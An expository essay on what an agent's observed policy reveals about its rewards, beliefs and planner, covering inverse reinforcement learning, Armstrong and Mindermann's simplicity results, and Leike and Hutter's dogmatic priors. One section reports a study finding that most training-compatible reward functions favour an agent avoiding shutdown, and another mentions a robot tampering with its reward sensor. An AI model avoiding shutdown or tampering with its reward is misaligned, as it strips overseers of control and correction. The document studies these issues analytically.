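# Invariant properties shared by all rationalizations of a learned policy

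## What it means for a property to hold under every rationalization

A rationalization of an agent's behavior is a set of beliefs and goals, plus a way of choosing actions based on them, that would produce exactly that behavior. Most behavior has many rationalizations. For example, someone who sets out with an umbrella may expect rain and like being dry, or may expect sun and just like umbrellas, and a passer-by who sees only the umbrella cannot tell which. Similarly, the makers of a trained AI system cannot tell what its aims are from the behavior they observe, since many different aims would produce it. A property of the system is invariant if it holds under every rationalization of that behavior.

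Economists face this problem when they infer preferences from purchases, and philosophers have long disputed how far a person's choices fix their beliefs and desires. In machine learning, it arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's objective from its actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that there can be several reasons for doing the same thing, so an observer should expect some ambiguity to remain. A common response is to add assumptions until only one explanation is left. The alternative is to make only the assumptions one believes and ask what the remaining explanations have in common.

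### The terms

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history of observations. "Take the umbrella if the sky is grey at breakfast, otherwise leave it" is a policy. The running example uses a simpler one, "take the umbrella", on a morning when the agent cannot yet tell what the weather will be. The theory usually assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) remark in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that such an observer has nothing to gain from watching any longer, because it can already predict every action.

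Everything else must be inferred. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or whole history. Suppose being dry adds 10 and carrying an umbrella subtracts 2. A rainy walk then scores 8 with the umbrella and 0 without it, while a sunny walk scores 8 with it and 10 without. A reward function assigns a number to each step in an environment, for example 10 for every dry day minus 2 for every day of carrying the umbrella. The observer models the agent as pursuing the discounted sum of these rewards. This sum, in which later days count for less, is one kind of utility.

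The hypothesis class is the set of environments that the observer models the agent as considering possible, here rain and sun. The prior is the set of weights the agent gives them before it has evidence, say 0.8 and 0.2. An agent with a low prior on rain can still come to expect it when clouds gather, but an agent whose hypothesis class lacks rain cannot.

A planner is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, including any biases and errors. One planner produces a policy that always picks the best act, another produces the same policy except that it leaves the umbrella behind one morning in ten, and a perverse one produces a policy that always picks the worst act. Regret is how much less reward a policy gets in an environment than the best policy for that environment. With the numbers above, taking the umbrella has a regret of 2 on a sunny day and 0 on a rainy one.

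### One choice, one inequality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with just this choice between taking an umbrella and leaving it. Write p(s) for the weight the agent gives to weather s, and u(s, a) for the utility of act a in that weather. An agent that maximizes expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities, takes the umbrella only if the average with it is at least as high as the average without it. Subtracting one from the other gives

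Σₛ p(s) [u(s, take) − u(s, leave)] ≥ 0.

An agent that expects rain with probability 0.8 and has the utilities above satisfies the condition: 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 2 = 6. An agent that expects rain with probability only 0.1, enjoys an umbrella in the sun (a gain of 3) and rather likes rain on its face (a loss of 1 from being covered) also satisfies it, because 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 3 = 2.6 is above zero. The two agents differ on whether rain is likely and on whether an umbrella is welcome in the rain or in the sun, so none of these can be a shared property.

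Any pair of beliefs and utilities that satisfies the inequality makes taking the umbrella a best act, so it counts as a rationalization. The rationalizations are therefore exactly the solutions of the inequality, and any property they all share must follow from it. They do share a little, since no rationalization has the agent preferring to leave the umbrella behind in every weather it thinks possible. But setting every utility to zero also satisfies the inequality, so one rationalization is that the agent cares about nothing.

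The inequality is a small case of a general condition. *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2015) characterizes the choices of a Bayesian expected-utility maximizer as those where the agent could not raise its utility by replacing one action with another every time it takes the first. Much of the looseness in the example comes from having only one choice. As *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* explains, certain theorems appear to show that a full preference order meeting the right conditions fixes an agent's beliefs completely, and its utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. Philosophers nevertheless often hold that dispositions to choose leave both badly underdetermined.

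### When data settle a question

The general definition needs an admissible class, the set of rationalizations an observer is willing to consider. In the umbrella example, this class was every pair of a prior and a utility function, with a planner that maximizes utility. A shared property is any function that takes the same value on every member of the class that produces the observed policy. The function may return a number, such as the probability of rain, or "true" or "false".

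Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, developed a test of this kind for unknown reward functions. They treat a data source as a function f, which takes the agent's true reward function and returns whatever the observer would see with unlimited data: a policy, say, or a ranking of possible histories. The question is another function g of the reward function, such as which policy would be best in some environment. The data settle the question exactly when, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

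f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The test compares two partitions of the reward functions. Skalse and colleagues define the invariance partition of f by putting two reward functions in the same cell whenever f has the same output for both. An observer can learn from f's data which cell contains the true reward function, but not where in the cell it lies. The question g partitions the reward functions in the same way, and f determines the answer to g when each cell of f lies inside a cell of g. They then write f ⪯ g and call f "no more ambiguous than" g.

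This ordering leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose the observer knows that the agent thinks rain and sun equally likely, and also knows how it ranks the four outcomes, from best to worst: a sunny walk without the umbrella, a sunny walk with it, a rainy walk with it, and a soaking. Utilities of 12, 10, 9 and 0 fit that ranking, and so do 12, 5, 4 and 0. With the first set, the agent takes the umbrella (an average of 9.5 against 6). With the second, it leaves the umbrella at home (4.5 against 6). Neither the ranking nor the choice determines the other.

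f settles g exactly when some procedure can compute the answer to g from the output of f alone. A policy therefore settles exactly those questions whose answers an observer could in principle calculate from it, given the assumptions. If f leaves a question open, so does anything computed from f. For example, an optimal policy can be computed from the agent's optimal Q-function, which gives the expected future reward of each action in each state, so the policy leaves open every question that the Q-function does.

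The test covers every possible output of f, so a question that fails it may still have an answer for one particular policy. If the observer knows the original utilities, 10 for being dry and −2 for carrying the umbrella, but not the agent's belief, the inequality becomes 8p − 2(1 − p) ≥ 0, where p is the agent's probability of rain. An agent that takes the umbrella has p of at least 0.2, so it may think rain likely or unlikely. An agent that leaves the umbrella at home has p of at most 0.2, so all rationalizations of its policy share the property "it thinks rain less likely than not".

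### Widening and narrowing the class

If the observer admits more explanations, those that fit before still fit, and new ones may fit too. A function that is constant on the larger set is also constant on the smaller one, but not necessarily vice versa, so widening the class can remove shared properties but never add any. The umbrella inequality depends on a planner that maximizes reward. If the observer also allows the perverse planner that picks the worst act, explanations in which the sum is negative fit too, and the inequality no longer holds for every explanation. If the observer allows every planner, then every reward function fits, by a no-free-lunch theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann.

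The policy itself stays the same however far we widen the set of rationalizations, because an explanation counts as a rationalization only if it produces that policy. The same is true of anything an observer can compute from the policy and known facts about the world. For example, an agent that always takes its umbrella is never caught in a shower without one, whatever it wants. Regret is also invariant if it is measured by a standard the observer chooses, but generally not if it is measured by the agent's own reward function, which differs between rationalizations.

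Narrowing the class yields more shared properties, but they are true of the agent only if the class contains the right explanation. The class may even contain no explanation that fits. Skalse and Abate mention a learning algorithm that assumes a deterministic policy but is given a random one. What it should conclude is undefined unless the algorithm is specified further. The econometrician Charles Manski calls the general principle the Law of Decreasing Credibility, by which inferences become less credible as the assumptions behind them grow stronger. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, adds that the law describes a tradeoff between power and credibility but provides no way to judge credibility.

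### Equalities, ranges and majorities

The strongest theorems about rationalizations identify a quantity that has exactly the same value under every admissible rationalization. Suppose the planner is noisy in a known way, so that the log odds of taking the umbrella equal the difference in expected utility between taking it and leaving it. This is the one-step case of Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of an agent that usually but not always picks the better act. If the agent takes the umbrella with probability 0.88, the sum in the inequality must equal ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The beliefs and preferences that go into the sum can still vary from one rationalization to another.

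Often the best available result is a range, such as p lying between 0.2 and 1. Econometricians call this partial identification, meaning that even perfect data would narrow an unknown to a set of values but not to a single one. Manski traces the idea through scattered forerunners, including Ragnar Frisch's 1934 bounds on the slope of a regression line when measurements contain errors. In 1949 Tjalling Koopmans distinguished the uncertainty caused by small samples from the uncertainty that would remain with an infinite sample. A systematic research program grew out of Manski's own 1989 work on missing data.

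Manski's basic bound can be illustrated with a survey. Suppose 80 percent of the people surveyed answer a question about income, and half of those who answer earn less than some figure. If nobody knows why the others didn't answer, the share of the whole population below the figure could be as low as 0.4, if none of the nonrespondents fall below it, or as high as 0.6, if all of them do. The width of this interval equals the share of missing answers, so a larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow it. Researchers can get a single number by assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents, but Manski thinks that assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. Skalse and colleagues cite his work as the model for their own, in which they describe the ambiguity that remains under given assumptions instead of adding assumptions to remove it.

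Ranges can also combine. Manski supposes that three clinicians' records put a survival probability in the intervals 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the true probability is the same for all their patients, it must lie in all three intervals, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest interval, 0.4 to 0.7, sets neither bound. Similarly, if the agent is given a heavier umbrella that costs 6 to carry and now prefers to go without, then 4p − 6(1 − p) ≤ 0, so p is at most 0.6. If its belief has not changed, p lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

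Skalse and Abate measure the ambiguity a data source leaves by the diameter of a set of reward functions, which is the greatest distance between any two of them, or the limit that such distances approach. The same measure applies to beliefs. With the light umbrella, the interval for p is 0.8 wide when the agent takes it and 0.2 wide when the agent leaves it. These are the worst and best cases for an observer who sees one choice.

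Other theorems establish only that a property holds for most rationalizations. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider the reward functions under which an agent's actions during training were optimal. In the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both qualify. They then place the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. Under assumptions that include little discounting and that the agent cannot return to any state seen in training, they prove that at least n times as many of these reward functions favor avoiding shutdown as favor accepting it, where n is the number of suitable states the agent can reach and keep revisiting. They compare reward functions within families that differ only in which state gets which reward, so they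 do not need a way to weigh infinitely many reward functions against each other.

Even if most compatible reward functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow that the agent will probably avoid it. To reach that conclusion, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a reward function from the compatible set uniformly at random, which they list as a simplification. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds the assumption implausible because systems carry over what they have learned in training to similar situations. The umbrella example shows how much the result can depend on the weighting. The agent that takes the light umbrella assigns rain a probability p between 0.2 and 1. If the weight is spread evenly over p, rain is more likely than not under 62.5 percent of the admissible beliefs. If it is spread evenly over the odds against rain, which run from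 0 to 4, the figure is 25 percent.

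## When the planner is unknown: why any reward fits and simplicity does not decide

People forget umbrellas, misjudge the odds of rain and put things off, so an observer may prefer to infer the planner along with the reward instead of assuming that the planner maximizes expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the policy then provides no information about the reward function. They also argued that preferring simple explanations, the usual solution to this kind of problem, does not help.

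In this setting, the observer knows the policy π and how the environment responds to every action. The policy picks one action in each state, and a reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. A planner p produces a policy from R, written p(R). The pair (p, R) is a rationalization of π when p(R) = π. Any false beliefs the agent has about its environment count as part of p.

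### Any reward function fits

Theorem 1 of the paper is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

Nobody thinks people plan like that, but less artificial planners would also work. If R rewards getting wet and the agent carries an umbrella on grey mornings, a planner with a strong umbrella habit makes R consistent with that behavior.

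Inverse reinforcement learning already had two well-known ambiguities. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, which is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. Watching an agent in too few environments also leaves the reward open, but an observer who knows that the agent is optimal can reduce this by watching it in more of them. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 remains however many environments the observer sees. In Bayesian terms, the probability of the policy given a reward function is

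P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

which has no value until the observer supplies P(p), a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what ought to be.

An assistant that must act on a person's behalf without knowing what they want can choose a compromise, but there is a limit to how tolerable that compromise can be in the worst case. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. It proves that if any error is possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to human behavior by treating it as a corrupted signal of human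 reward.

The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn under R, and let V be the assistant's total. The assistant's regret under R is M − V. Under −R, the best possible total is −m and the assistant earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the assistant does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap between M and m gives the bound. By Theorem 1, the person's behavior is compatible with both R and −R.

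In a small case, the assistant can limit its expected regret to exactly half the maximum. Suppose it must either hand over an umbrella or keep it, and one choice is worth 1 to the person and the other −1, but the assistant doesn't know which. Always handing it over risks a regret of 2, while tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 either way.

One referee thought this part added little to the earlier theorem and that the paper's real contribution was its result on simplicity (published review, NeurIPS 2018).

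### Three explanations without any psychology

That result starts from three rationalizations that exist for every policy. An example policy is "take the umbrella if the sky is grey at breakfast, otherwise leave it", which has two states, grey and clear, and two actions, take and leave.

The indifferent planner returns π for every reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann pair it with a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. They pair it with the reward function R_π, which gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The anti-greedy planner, which they pair with −R_π, picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

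| Planner | Grey: take | Grey: leave | Clear: take | Clear: leave | How it yields the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the numbers and returns π |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the higher number in each state |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the lower number in each state |

All three planners take the umbrella when the sky is grey and leave it when the sky is clear. With the first planner, the agent wants nothing and acts by rote. With the second, it wants only to do what it does. With the third, it hates everything it does and always chooses the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann call these planner-reward pairs degenerate.

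The anti-greedy pair is an instance of a general reversal. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. If p(R) = π, then −p applied to −R also gives π, so for every rationalization there is another with the opposite reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate opposite rewards with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably can't win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives in this hand, and her call fits both.

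### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

Many kinds of inference rely on a preference for simplicity to choose among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any ten points, but most people would still bet on the smooth one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They compare the degenerate pairs with the simplest possible rationalization.

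Their argument uses six basic operations, each of which a short program can carry out. One applies a planner to a reward function, which recovers π from any rationalization. Two others turn π into the indifferent planner or into the reward function R_π. The remaining three attach the zero reward to a planner, attach the greedy planner to a reward function, and put a minus sign on both halves of a pair. Chained together, these operations convert any rationalization into any of the degenerate ones. For instance, applying p to R, building the indifferent planner from the result and attaching the zero reward gives the first row of the table. If no chain adds more than c bits, then for every rationalization (p, R),

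K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

So if the simplest rationalization takes 10,000 bits and c is 100, none of the degenerate pairs takes more than 10,100.

Adding minus signs turns a program for (p, R) into one for its reversed twin, (−p, −R), and lengthens it by at most c bits. Adding them again restores the original pair, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove both of these results for a given c, but they only argue that c is small, because it depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the chains add at most c bits, and point out that in most standard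 languages choosing the highest-scoring action takes little more than a loop and a comparison. They leave it to intuition how small c has to be. The NeurIPS referee had objected to a similar constant in the submitted version, because the number of programs within C bits of the shortest can grow exponentially with C.

The explanation people would consider reasonable could still be among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is not. By "reasonable" they mean in agreement with human judgments about rationality, and they give several reasons to think that a reasonable planner-reward pair contains a great deal of extra information.

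A reasonable planner-reward pair must specify the size of every bias in every situation. Anchoring, for example, is the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence judgments. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account has to state how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to settle questions on which people disagree. American and Indian subjects explained the same behavior differently in a 1984 study. People also disagree about the rational answer in the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A particular division of behavior into aims and errors therefore contains information about whoever made it. Centuries of work on rationality have produced no simple procedure for making this division.

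Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If long running times count against an explanation, the indifferent pair is not penalized, because it runs the policy only once. The greedy pair has to run the policy once for each available action to find which one earns the 1. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting the planner read the reward function's source code, find π in it and run π directly, though they only sketch the proof. Penalizing only the reward's complexity favors the zero reward, and penalizing only the planner's complexity favors the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

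### What every explanation still shares

Besides the policy itself, all rationalizations share a lower limit on complexity. Since a short program turns (p, R) into π,

K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c.

An account of an agent's aims and reasoning can't be much simpler than the shortest program that behaves as the agent does. The indifferent pair comes within a few bits of this lower bound, so no much higher bound could hold for every rationalization.

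The limit applies to the pair as a whole. If behavior is complicated, the planner and the reward function cannot both be simple, but either one can contain almost all of the complexity. In the indifferent pair it is the planner, and in the greedy pair it is the reward. Behavior can also look more complicated than it is. Perfect chess play has a low K because a short program can produce it by searching every line of play, although the program would take impossibly long to run.

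For any two actions in a state, one rationalization ranks the first higher, another ranks the second higher, and a third ranks them equally, so the direction of preference is not shared. An observer who allows for every possible planner cannot even conclude that an agent likes what it consistently pursues. Fixing the planner would remove only part of this ambiguity, because a suitable prior can make almost any policy optimal.

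### Kokotajlo's reply

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, may be enough to identify the intended planner-reward pair. He accepted that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest rationalization, but suggested that the intended pair could be the shortest program that generates the policy. The degenerate pairs would then all be slightly longer because they contain the policy, so a search that tried shorter programs first would find the intended pair before them. He wrote that the arguments for the conjecture show that the intended pair is complex, but that the question is whether it is more complex than the shortest program for the policy, which must also be complex.

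He also thought the argument proved too much, because it would equally show that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions. One could instead combine an empty initial state with a "law" that lists everything that happens, or put all of history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that works.

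Armstrong answered that the intended pair determines both the policy and how far the agent falls short of its own aims in every state, so a program for the pair must be long enough to generate the policy and this table of biases. It could be as short as a program for the policy alone only if some simple procedure derived the biases from the policy, and nobody has found one. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* states this as the claim that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy does. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the point in dispute, because the biases need no extra bits if the shortest program for the policy generates it from the intended pair.

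*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a better answer to the comparison with physics. A theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity prescribes makes the same predictions as general relativity, so an engineer could use either. But reward functions that predict the same behavior are not interchangeable, because a machine that maximizes one may act very differently from a machine that maximizes another.

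Kokotajlo's objection succeeds against the conjecture, which is unproved and probably false for some artificial agents. If engineers write a program as a search procedure plus a scoring rule, there may be no shorter description of what it does. Even then, the reversed pair remains a possible explanation, because a search for the lowest score with all the signs changed is about equally short to describe. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit. If the reversed pair is 3 bits longer, it has an eighth of the original's weight, and no further observation of behavior can change that ratio.

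Kokotajlo himself suspected that simplicity would not be enough. He suggested that the simplest model of a human mind may not divide into a planner and a reward. People would then be left to argue about which of its parts to treat as the goals.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much an observer must assume to infer a person's rewards. They began by assuming that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This does not rule out an agent that minimizes −r in every task, because it behaves exactly like one that maximizes r. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks.

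Their demonstrators were simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, overestimated the risk of slipping, or underestimated it. Half of the 12 kinds also chose actions with some randomness. A neural network learned the planner and the rewards together. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward the resulting plans earned.

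The share averaged 86.4 percent when they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, and was 2.6 percent when they did not. Yet the network without this initial training predicted actions better. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4 percent of moves in new grids with rearranged walls, compared with 63.6 percent for the other network. It thus predicted behavior well but inferred a nearly useless reward function, as the theory allows.

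Knowing the rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks raised the average to 89.5 percent. Assuming an optimal demonstrator gave 67.0 percent, and assuming a Boltzmann-rational one gave 79.7. Learning the planner therefore helped, but the network's imprecision lowered the average by about as much as learning raised it. With an optimal demonstrator and an exact model of its planning, the share was 98.1 percent, about 11 points more than either learning method achieved. The problems were small and simulated, and no human data was used.

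Later work has mostly studied how much an observer can infer under a given assumption about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who assumes only that the agent is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average regret shrinks toward zero as it gains experience. In general, this observer can identify only the agent's preferred action in each state. If the agent ends up always taking the umbrella, the observer learns that this is its first choice, but not how much it would mind going without. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, the agent's choices among inferior actions become informative, and the error in the inferred reward function has a bound that depends on how often the agent visits each state.

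*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes a planner model and examines how wrong that model can be before the conclusions fail. Skalse and Abate give necessary and sufficient conditions for this under each of the standard planner models.

### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Since Theorem 1 applies to human observers as well, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that observing behavior alone cannot supply. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as approximately rational. One example is Shah and colleagues' assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal. *The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that modeling human values as a utility function is itself a normative commitment.

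*Normative assumptions* proposes treating expressions of regret, in the everyday sense, as evidence about reward. Suppose a woman leaves her umbrella at home on a grey morning, gets soaked and says she wishes she had taken it. One explanation is that she wants to stay dry but is forgetful. Another is that she prefers to walk without carrying anything, planned perfectly, and says such things to be sociable. Both explanations predict the same actions and words, so her remark alone favors neither. An observer who assumes that people usually mean their regrets will give more weight to the first explanation. If the two were equally likely at first and the assumption multiplies the odds of the first by nine, the probability of that explanation rises to 90 percent. Starting with odds of nine to one in its favor would have the same effect, so a normative assumption can also be expressed as a prior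 over pairs of planners and rewards.

Knowledge of a person's other values can play the same role. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), Ben picks up a can of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have picked up the wrong can. An AI that already knows he hates anchovies has reason to infer a mistake, but it could not have learned of his dislike from seeing him pick up the can.

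It is unclear how many such assumptions an observer would need. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic case in which a few labelled examples are enough, such as "the anchoring bias is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". An algorithm with a rough concept of preference could then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. Without the labels, it would treat the same texts as more human behavior to predict. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases do not form separate categories. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste preference and quite unlike hindsight bias, so the algorithm would make mistakes on cases the labels did not cover, and making it more intelligent would not help.

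## When the utility is known: what a policy reveals about the prior and hypothesis class

Suppose the observer knows the utility function and knows that the agent maximizes expected utility, but does not know the agent's hypothesis class or prior. A policy can narrow these down when the agent decides only once. By the umbrella inequality, for example, an agent that takes the light umbrella must give rain a probability of at least 0.2. A policy reveals much less about the agent's beliefs when the agent acts many times and its actions affect what it gets to see.

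### A prior for every policy

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI has a universal prior, meaning one that gives every computable environment a positive weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. It receives rewards between 0 and 1 along with its observations, so its goal is known. The weights are usually set by program length, which depends on the programming language, so there are many universal priors. To find out how much the choice of prior matters, Leike and Hutter constructed two under which AIXI behaves very badly.

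They call the first one the indifference prior. It requires a finite lifetime, meaning that the agent cares only about the rewards of the first m steps. Suppose there are two actions, and before the first step a fair coin is tossed for each of the m steps, with the results hidden from the agent. On each step where the coin lands heads, the two actions swap effects. Whichever action the agent picks, it is equally likely to get the effect of either one, and past swaps carry no information about later ones. Nothing the agent does changes its expected reward, so every policy is optimal. Theorem 6 of the paper shows that a universal prior can have this form. It uses a programming language in which every program starts with m bits that specify the steps on which the actions swap effects.

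An agent with this prior does care about its rewards but believes it cannot influence them. This belief rationalizes any policy, but only as one of many equally good ones. Leike and Hutter's second construction, the dogmatic prior, makes a chosen policy strictly better than all others.

The dogmatic prior is built from a computable policy π and a universal mixture ξ, which is the average of all the environments weighted by some universal prior. A new environment ν behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent deviates from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The dogmatic prior gives weight 1/2 to ν and weight ε/2 to ξ, where ε is a small positive number.

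While the agent follows π, both environments predict the same observations, so no evidence can change the ratio of their weights. After scaling to add up to 1, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. An agent that deviates gets nothing in ν and at most 1, the highest possible value, in ξ. Therefore, if it expects more than ε from continuing with π,

value of deviating ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε < value of continuing.

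With ε = 0.1, the agent expects at most about 0.09 from any deviation, so it will not experiment while it expects 0.3 from following its current policy. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

Theorem 7 states this result under two conditions. The policy π must be computable, since otherwise ν would not be among the environments AIXI considers. The expected reward from continuing to follow π must also stay above ε, because an agent that expects almost no reward gives up little by trying something else. Neither condition matters if the agent has a finite lifetime of m steps. There are then only finitely many histories, so π can be computed from a table of its actions, and ε can be set below the lowest expected reward after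 any history. Corollary 9 concludes that for any policy, some universal mixture makes the policy's action the only optimal one after every history of up to m steps that the policy can produce.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) restates the corollary under the heading "With Finite Horizon Every Policy is Bayes Optimal" and specifies that the policy must be deterministic. A randomized policy can never be the only optimal one, because every action it mixes must be equally good. The indifference prior rationalizes randomized policies too.

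An agent known to love being dry might go out without an umbrella every day of a rainy year. It may believe that picking one up would leave it soaked for the rest of its life. It has never picked one up, so nothing it has seen counts against this belief.

### What the policy still rules out

This freedom is more limited than with an unknown planner, where every reward function fits every policy. Here every policy fits some prior, but most priors fit only some policies, so observing the policy rules out some priors. The remaining priors form a convex set, such as the interval from 0.2 to 1 in the umbrella example. If a policy is optimal under two priors, it is also optimal under any weighted average of them, because its expected utility under the average is the same weighted average of its expected utilities under the two priors.

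All universal priors that rationalize a policy also agree in the long run on how much reward the agent expects from continuing to follow it. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem of Hutter's that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. The theorem applies whenever the true environment has positive weight, so it applies under every universal prior. The priors may still disagree forever about how much reward the agent would get by acting differently.

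Dogmatic priors can seem contrived, and Leike and Hutter measure how contrived they are by the length of the program that translates one programming language into another. Running the dogmatic language on an ordinary one takes a program about as long as a full description of π, so the prior contains a copy of the policy, as the reward function R_π did in the greedy explanation. Translating in the other direction takes only about log₂(1/ε) bits, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. One could require short translations both ways, but Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard language. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a score for goal-directedness that penalizes complex priors.

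The observer can also assume a smaller hypothesis class. Leike and Hutter mention that dogmatic priors do no lasting harm in the class of Markov decision processes (environments whose next state depends only on the current state and action) where the agent can always return to any state. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as time passes, the value of a Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible value. Under these assumptions, no prior can rationalize the policy of an agent that performs badly forever in such an environment.

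### Different hypotheses, same mixture

Even an observer who could pin down the agent's predictions completely would not learn its hypotheses. Write V(π, e) for the expected utility of policy π in environment e, and w(e) for the prior weight of e. As Leike's thesis notes, the weighted average of a policy's values across environments equals its value in the mixture:

Σₑ w(e) V(π, e) = V(π, ξ), where ξ = Σₑ w(e) e.

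A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes the left-hand side. The right-hand side depends on the prior and the hypothesis class only through the mixture ξ, so two agents with different hypotheses but the same mixture have the same optimal policies.

Suppose two agents move to a new town. The first believes that each day is rainy with some fixed probability and initially considers all probabilities from 0 to 1 equally likely. The second has a single hypothesis, that after k rainy days out of n, the next day is rainy with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace showed that the first agent's predictions follow the same formula. After 8 rainy days out of 10, for instance, both expect rain with probability 9/12, or 0.75. Their predictions always match, even though the first agent is learning which of infinitely many hypotheses is true and the second has only one.

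The equation holds for every utility function, so giving the agents other goals would not distinguish them. The number of hypotheses an agent has is therefore not a shared property, nor is whether it has ever changed its mind about which one is true. Statements about the mixture can still be shared, for example that the agent does not consider ten dry days in a row impossible.

### Low regret and the largest class that fits

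Regret does depend on how a prior divides into hypotheses. Kosoy has pointed out this difference: one can measure a policy's performance under a prior without specifying the division, but not its regret. The regret of π in environment e is

Reg(π, e) = max V(π′, e) − V(π, e),

where π′ ranges over all policies. The first term differs between environments, so the average regret depends on which environments count as separate hypotheses.

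In the umbrella example, the chance of rain is 80 percent. If rain and sun are separate hypotheses, taking the umbrella has an average regret of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, since only the sunny case adds regret. If the agent has the single hypothesis "rain with probability 0.8", the regret is 0, because taking the umbrella is the best policy for that environment. The policy and the mixture are the same in both cases. Dividing the mixture into hypotheses differently changes the average regret of every policy by the same amount, so it does not affect which policy has the lowest.

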